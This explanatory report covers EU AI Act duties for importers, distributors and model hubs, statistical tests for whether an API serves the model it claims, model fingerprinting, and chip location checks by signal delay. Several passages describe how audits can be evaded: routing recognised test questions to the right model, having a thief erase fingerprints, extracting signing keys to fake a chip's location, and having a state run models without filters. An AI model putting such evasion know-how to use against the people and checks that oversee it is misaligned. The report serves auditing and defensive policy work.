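BIS expects AI chip suppliers to find out who will use their chips. European Union product law similarly requires importers and shops to look for a safety mark before they sell a toy or a medical device. The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), extends this system to some AI software.

The duty covers "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The label therefore depends on what the provider says the system is for, rather than on how capable it is. The most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have a separate "systemic risk" label that importers and distributors don't have to check for.

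### What importers and distributors must verify

If a Toronto company makes software that ranks job applicants and a Rotterdam company puts it on the EU market under the Toronto company's name, the Rotterdam company is the importer. A Vienna software shop that resells it is a distributor. RGPD's *Article 23 Obligations of importers*, an online copy of that part of the Act, lists the importer's checks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 24* lists the distributor's.

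| What must exist | Importer checks? | Distributor checks? | What the checker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Yes | No | An outside assessor's certificate, or only the provider's declaration |
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Whatever the provider shares |
| CE marking, declaration of conformity and instructions | Yes | Yes | The mark and the documents |
| A representative in the EU | Yes | No | A name and a contract |
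| The provider's quality management system | No | Yes | Mostly the provider's word |
| The importer's name and address | Supplies them | Yes | The details on the product or its documents |

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data and human oversight. Of the systems with listed purposes, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor. The Toronto company therefore assesses its own software, signs a declaration that the software complies and adds the CE marking, the EU's sign of conformity. The importer has to confirm that the company took these steps, but doesn't have to repeat the assessment.

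Both companies must also hold back a product if they have reason to think it breaks the requirements. The distributor has to judge this from the information it already has. If a customer has shown the Vienna shop that the software marks down older applicants, the shop probably can't keep selling it just because it has a CE marking. If the problem emerges after a sale, the shop must correct, withdraw or recall the product, or make sure someone else does.

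An importer or distributor that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for a small one, so a small importer with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. If the Vienna shop sold the software under its own brand, it would legally become the provider and take over the Toronto company's duties.

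### A CE mark on a download

Under *Recital 129*, part of the EU AI Act's introductory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a product with AI built in should carry a physical CE mark. When a face-recognition camera made in Canada arrives at Rotterdam, for example, a customs officer can look for the mark, the importer's address and the number of any outside assessor, and can hold the camera if the mark or documents are missing.

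The recruitment software arrives as a download, so customs has no shipment to hold, and an official could check it only once it was on sale. *Article 48*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires digital products to carry a digital mark that people can easily reach through the product's interface, a machine-readable code or other electronic means. The official could open the program, find the mark and ask the importer for the declaration, which the importer must keep for ten years.

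Anyone can copy an image of a CE mark, and Article 48 doesn't require a technical link between the mark and a particular version of the software. If the Toronto company updates its program every week, the same mark may appear on versions that nobody has assessed. However, the declaration must contain an unambiguous reference identifying the system, and a provider could use a hash for this, as in Marram's signed manifest.

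If the mark, declaration or registration is missing, the authorities give the provider a deadline to fix this, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. They restrict or withdraw the product only if the provider doesn't comply.

For most listed purposes, the provider must also register the system in an EU database before selling it. The checks listed for importers and distributors do not include registration. But a public authority must check the database before using a system, and must not use one that is missing from it.

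Registration could help a distributor with the harder problem of working out whether an unmarked product needed a mark. A provider that decides its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's purpose is on the list, must register the system and document its reasoning. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal, simplified this entry by removing the short summary of reasons that the provider would have had to include. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but distributors can no longer read even the summary.

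### High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028

No importer or distributor has yet had to make these checks on an AI system. The checks were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but the July amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessors. The articles on marking and registration kept their original date, but they cover little until the classification rules start.

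Even then, a missing mark won't always be a reason to refuse a product. If the Toronto company lawfully sells one copy of its software before 2 December 2027, Regulation 2026/1744 lets it and its resellers keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The Vienna shop would need to know when the first copy went on sale and whether the design had changed significantly since. Significant change is harder to judge for a program that changes every week than for a lift. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

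Before the duties began, the amendment also narrowed them by moving machinery to a part of the Act where the importer and distributor articles don't apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit the checking duties for AI systems in those products.

### Models with systemic risk

Suppose the company behind Marram trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and then published the weights. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission keeps a public list of such models. The model doesn't need a CE mark, and nobody who redistributes it has to check the list.

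The gap comes from the definitions. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, which prints definitions alongside the text, "making available on the market" covers the supply of either an AI system or a general-purpose model, even free of charge. But the Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, and its definition of an importer is also limited to systems.

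A model provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, unless the model is open-source and has no systemic risk. The representative must verify that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties. A representative with reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This provides an outside check on the paperwork, but the provider chooses the representative, who can't block a download.

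The rules therefore depend heavily on the provider's own account. Ansari cites a critique by Carey, who argues that relying on systemic risk leaves much of the definition of the danger to private companies. Ansari also cites Kontosis, who finds that the Act gives duties to model developers but leaves it largely unresolved who is accountable for harm after deployment.

The Commission can test a provider's account. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties. It can take four steps:

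1. It can ask the provider for documents, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request access through an API or to the source code.
3. It can ask the provider to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
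4. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or ignoring a request.

The AI Office may hold talks with the provider before requesting a restriction, and the Commission can make any promises the provider makes in them binding. By contrast, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June took effect immediately. The European process gives a company more chance to dispute the evidence, but a dangerous model could remain available during the talks.

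### Weights that people have already copied

How much a restriction achieves depends on where the copies of the model are.

| Where the model is | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers | The provider | Stop serving EU users |
| The provider's page on a hub | The provider or the hub | Remove the files |
| A copy on someone else's page | That person or the hub | Remove it, once someone identifies it |
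| A copy inside a company's product | The company, or the authority supervising the product | Take the product off the market |
| A copy on a private computer | Its owner | Delete it voluntarily |

The Act defines a recall as returning an AI *system* to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. This definition fits model weights poorly, because sending a weights file back doesn't remove the copy, and the publisher can't disable it.

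An authority could still act against products built on the model. If a German bank used a withdrawn model in a credit-scoring system, officials could examine that system under the high-risk rules once those apply. The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the July amendment let it enter that company's premises and copy records. The AI Office would have much more trouble finding someone who runs the weights at home.

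Commission requests under Article 93 go to the model's provider, so the Commission would need another legal route to order a hub to remove copies. The most likely route is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. It generally protects a host from liability for illegal content uploaded by users if the host doesn't know about it, but the host must act promptly once it does. The AI Act leaves this protection in place. If a withdrawn model counts as illegal content, which is arguable, a notice identifying the page would put pressure on the hub to remove it. The hub could then use hashes to find identical files, but not compressed versions.

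### Are model hubs distributors?

The Act regulates providers, product manufacturers, deployers (organisations that use AI), representatives, importers and distributors. It does not list model hubs, and there appears to be no official decision on which category fits them. The category probably depends on what the hub hosts.

The distributor rules are hard to apply to a page that offers only model weights, because those rules cover AI systems. According to the Act's introductory text, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model's provider is the person who developed it and published it under their own name, while the hub stores the files.

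The case is stronger for finished applications. Hugging Face lets users publish these as "Spaces", which run in a web browser. If a Space ranks job applicants, it is an AI system with a high-risk purpose, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt it. Hugging Face helps to make the Space available, and the law covers free supply if it is part of a commercial activity. Hugging Face would then have to check for a CE mark before letting anyone use the Space.

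*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined the widgets Hugging Face supplies to let visitors generate images directly from a model's page. Hugging Face turned them on by default for public models, although the model's owner could change the settings. The paper suggests that Hugging Face could arguably be both the provider and the deployer in some of these cases, even though it has no control over the model.

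The main practical objection is scale. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, counted about 1.46 million Spaces and three million models on Hugging Face. At one minute per Space, one person would need about 24,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work, to decide which had a high-risk purpose. The Digital Services Act also bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users upload. A hub that faced a fine for each mistake might remove harmless research tools to be safe.

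Model cards, the descriptions on models' pages, would give a hub little information for checking compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million cards and found that 1,394, or 0.033 per cent, mentioned the AI Act. About four-fifths of those contained statements about compliance or who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two. Some owners said their system might be high-risk, while others passed responsibility to their users. One owner treated a figure from the Commission's non-binding guidelines as if it were a threshold in the Act. The search would have missed cards that met a requirement without naming the law, so these numbers don't measure how many publishers comply.

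Users don't fill the gap either. The researchers found only 15 discussions that alleged violations. One person started ten of them, and other users reported that person as spam in three.

Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to make such material, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards when it is a foreseeable result. It applies to whoever first puts such a system on the market and to anyone who uses one to make this material. A hub that only hosts another person's model has no new duty to check it, although the general rules on illegal content still apply.

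Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want hubs to run automated checks and notify publishers who need to document compliance, partly because the hubs themselves might be liable. A hub could also ask everyone who uploads an application to choose its purpose from the Act's list. If someone chose recruitment, the hub would keep the page private until they added a declaration of conformity and a CE mark. This would catch publishers who had forgotten the paperwork, with little extra work for everyone else. A publisher who called the same program a "text sorter" would pass the check, and the hub would probably find out only if a user complained.

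## Testing from outside whether a restriction is obeyed

A hub that asks publishers to declare a program's purpose relies on their honesty, but outsiders can test some other claims for themselves. A customer can compare a hosted model's answers with those of a known copy, and a distant server can time a chip's replies to work out how far away the chip could be.

### Is the service running the model it names?

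Suppose a cloud company promises to give the full version of a hypothetical model, Marram, only to vetted security firms, and to give unvetted customers a weaker version, Marram Lite. A regulator opens an ordinary account to check. Asking the model its name proves little, because the company can instruct it to give any name. Comparing single answers doesn't work either, because a language model generates its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time.

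The regulator can compare many answers instead. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the statistical test that later work builds on. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same possible answers with the same probabilities.

Their preferred measure lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. It then combines three averages:

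difference = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, a service answer should match a reference answer about as well as two reference answers match each other, so the terms roughly cancel and leave a difference near zero. Statisticians call this difference the maximum mean discrepancy.

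For example, take the prompt "In the garden I saw" and answers of four words. The reference copy gives "a small grey cat" and "a small black cat". The service gives "the old brown dog" and "the old grey dog". The two reference answers match in three positions, and so do the two service answers. Of the four pairs that mix the sets, only one has a match ("grey"), so the average is 0.25:

3 + 3 − 2 × 0.25 = 5.5

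The tester judges whether 5.5 is large by regrouping the four answers at random and recalculating the score. There are only two other ways to split them into pairs, and these give −3.5 and −2. The real grouping has the highest score of the three, but that would happen a third of the time even if the same model had written all four answers. Four answers are therefore too few to show whether more than one model wrote them. Ten answers from each side allow 92,378 groupings, so a real grouping that scores above nearly all the others is much stronger evidence.

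Gao and colleagues tried the test on altered versions of five models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. Some versions were compressed, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their text. With the false alarm rate set at 5 per cent, the median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. The test detected all complete swaps from one model to another except those within the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75 per cent in the examples the paper gives. A restricted model and its permitted version are likely to be related in this way.

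In the summer of 2024 the team tested 31 live endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression or a wrong setting can also cause a difference, so it isn't proof of dishonesty. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says the team shared nothing with the companies before publication.

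The test result also doesn't determine which label applies, because a compressed copy of Marram might fail to match the original but still need the same label.

### Swaps that are hard to detect

A dishonest company can use a different model for only some of its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied companies that mix two models at random, or recognise test questions and send those to the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposed a test that needs only one answer from the service to each prompt, so an audit looks more like ordinary traffic. The tester ranks that answer among about 100 from a reference copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

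Honest companies run the same model with different settings. One may use a higher temperature, which makes word choices more varied, while another adds standing instructions to every request. A test strict enough to detect a switch to a slightly different model may wrongly flag both companies.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted both earlier tests to tolerate such variation. On short answers, neither test then detected a service that used a different model for 10 per cent of 200 requests. The team's method calculates how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, adjusting for the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that remain extremely surprising and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a limit, which is between five and eight out of 200 depending on the model and the type of request. A 10 per cent swap puts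 about 20 answers from the other model in the batch, so the method detects the swap if enough of them are extremely surprising.

The table gives detection rates for a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, but uses a different model for 10 per cent of 200 requests.

| Model used for the swapped answers | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
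| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect. On longer answers from the developer's platform, the detection rate stayed at or below 7 per cent even when the team swapped the model for a quarter of the requests. The false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 ordinary honest endpoints. But the method flagged another endpoint, which openly adds its own instructions, in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with longer ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the company about its settings before accusing it of a swap.

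Mei and colleagues work for TokenRhythm Technologies and tested their own method on mixtures they had made themselves. A trial by someone else, against a company trying to avoid detection, would be more convincing.

The method also needs the named model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT. A regulator could still use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. It could also compare the developer's current answers with ones saved a month earlier, which would reveal a change but not whether the original model was the right one.

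Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so harmless prompts might produce no difference between them. To test the safeguards, a tester would have to send requests that Fable's filters should block, probably with the developer's permission, since an ordinary account could be banned for sending them.

Some designs require more cooperation from the provider. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that tests like those of Gao and Zhu establish only that a batch of answers fits a model's distribution. If the provider also shares the seed, the number that starts the model's random choices, a checker with the weights can try to reproduce a particular answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes giving secret verification material to a trusted auditor, who examines only the reasoning summaries that any user can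 see.

A mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer would remove most of the doubt, but generating one takes too much computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to generate the proof for one prediction from a small image model.

### Tests of ancestry

An investigator may instead want to know whether a model descends from a restricted one. An identity test is unsuitable for this because a fine-tuned copy is a different model. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. An ancestry test has to recognise when a changed model is still too similar to its parent for the similarity to be a coincidence.

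If the investigator has both files, she can compare the weights directly. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have nearly unrelated weights, even if their designs are identical. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. Cosine similarity measures this closeness: it is 1 for two identical lists of numbers and near 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose fine-tuning adds random changes 1 per cent as large as the weights themselves:

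1 ÷ √(1 + 0.01²) = 0.99995

Even if compression added rounding errors of 10 per cent, the similarity would be about 0.995. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they suggest why ordinary fine-tuning or compression would not hide a copy from someone with both files.

Someone can try to hide a copied model by rearranging its internal units along with their connections, which changes the positions of the weights but not the model's answers. The investigator would have to undo the rearrangement before comparing the weights. The comparison would not detect a distilled model, because its weights are new.

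If the suspect model is behind an API, an investigator can examine only its answers. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that members of a family usually clustered together, probably because of shared training data. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart. Investigators also can't tell from closeness who copied whom, since two companies may have independently fine-tuned the same public model.

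The developer can prepare better evidence before release. Zhu and colleagues describe fingerprinting methods that train a model to give an unusual response to a secret prompt. Suppose Marram's developer plants ten such responses, each of which an unrelated model would give by chance once in a thousand tries. If later fine-tuning erased seven of them, the remaining three would still be strong evidence, because an unrelated model would match three or more about once in eight million tests. But a thief who discovered the prompts could train the model to stop giving the responses.

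A text watermark added by the software that generates the text is less useful for stolen weights, because the thief can run them with other software. *The Open Weight Paradox* lists watermarking among the safeguards against distillation, but accepts that it can only help trace misuse afterwards.

Gao and colleagues measured whether two models differed, not whether one came from the other, so their detection rates are not error rates for ancestry. To measure those, a researcher would have to test many known descendants and unrelated models, and report fine-tuning and compression separately. Even a small rate of false matches would matter on a large hub. If a test found 90 per cent of a restricted model's 500 descendants among two million models, and wrongly matched 0.1 per cent of the rest, it would flag about 450 real descendants and 2,000 unrelated models. A match could justify asking for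 training records, but not removing a model automatically.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a key built into its hardware. The server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

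A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use the larger limits in the last column.

| Round trip | Limit if the signal uses fibre | Limit if it might use radio |
|---|---|---|
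| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, where the regulator has a timing server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so a reply after 40 milliseconds is inconclusive. The chip could be in China or near the server on a slow connection.

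The test works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a timing server there would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border, or even sooner if the signal might travel by radio.

The reply shows where the signing key is, not where the chip's computing circuits are. If smugglers could extract the key, a small device in Kuala Lumpur could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. A missed reply is also ambiguous, since the chip may be smuggled, broken or in a data centre with no internet connection. The test doesn't identify the user either, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting the chip remotely, because the chip's location wouldn't change.

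Cloud companies' records can show which region handled a request, as Ansari notes, but not which physical chip processed it, so they don't replace the test.

### Chip makers and the Chip Security Act

Chip makers have given mixed accounts of whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a pending bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. His account comes from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, retold in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

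The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March. Press accounts disagree about what it requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a House committee's press release, says the bill makes location verification mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

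The committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, explains most of the disagreement. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to help verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but Commerce could choose among several kinds, including timed signals and periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea adds that some existing business practices could count, and that Commerce could waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

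Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill's periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced, which would make it easier for a buyer to fool inspectors with dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case. The bill doesn't appear to stop Commerce from making surprise visits, so the effectiveness of inspections would depend largely on the rules Commerce writes.

Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval they needed had agreed. Her report relies on unnamed sources, who said the bill had changed little in negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

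### Ansari's ratings of what is ready

Ansari's survey of controls on running models gives a wider view of which checks are available. He began with 27 candidate methods and kept those that were distinct from one another and that had both an academic source and evidence in the documentation of AI providers. This left twenty, which he rated on a four-point scale:

- currently deployable, if a major provider already uses the basic technology (fifteen methods)
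- near-term, if the parts exist but need integration or scaling up (two)
- in need of research, if important parts are missing (two)
- speculative, if the method is only an idea (one)

When he was unsure between two readiness ratings, he chose the lower one. His evidence came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documents dated May 2026.

The fifteen include account checks, usage records and output filters, which mostly require an outsider to trust the provider. Providers also publish capability test results, but Ansari found none that signs them cryptographically. Methods that would give an outsider stronger proof of which model answered a request are less ready. He rates hardware attestation of a running model as near-term, but signed certificates for individual answers and mathematical proofs of the computation as still needing research.

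He then judged each method against attackers with different skill levels and roles, such as a user or the operator of the model. Against a state that runs the model on its own servers, seventeen methods were inadequate and three gave only partial protection: attestation, signatures on the model's use of software tools, and limits on request rates. Most of the seventeen fail because the state can switch off the provider's meters and filters, or run the model without them.

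To test his readiness ratings, Ansari had an engineer from outside the field rate seven randomly chosen methods without seeing his answers. They agreed on five. On the other two, the engineer chose a rating one step less ready. Cohen's kappa measures how far such agreement exceeds chance. Five out of seven is 71.4 per cent, and given how often each rater used each rating, chance alone would produce about 38.8 per cent:

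(0.714 − 0.388) ÷ (1 − 0.388) = 0.53

Ansari's main figure is 0.74, from a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. He chose that version before comparing the ratings. With only seven methods, a single changed rating would move it by about 0.13, so neither figure is precise.

The engineer didn't rate the methods against attackers, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's judgement alone. Its main reason, that a provider's filter has no effect on a computer that doesn't run it, is easy to check. Some of Ansari's other ratings are more doubtful. He counts published capability tests as adequate against even the most skilled person who fine-tunes a model, but acknowledges that such a person could skip the test or submit a different model. He also searched the providers' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full.

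Ansari thinks the easiest improvement would be for providers to offer attestation through the APIs that customers already use. The hardware can produce the reports, and he attributes the delay to product decisions. Customers could then check which model was running without sending hundreds of test prompts, though a state might still get around the check by compromising the keys behind it.
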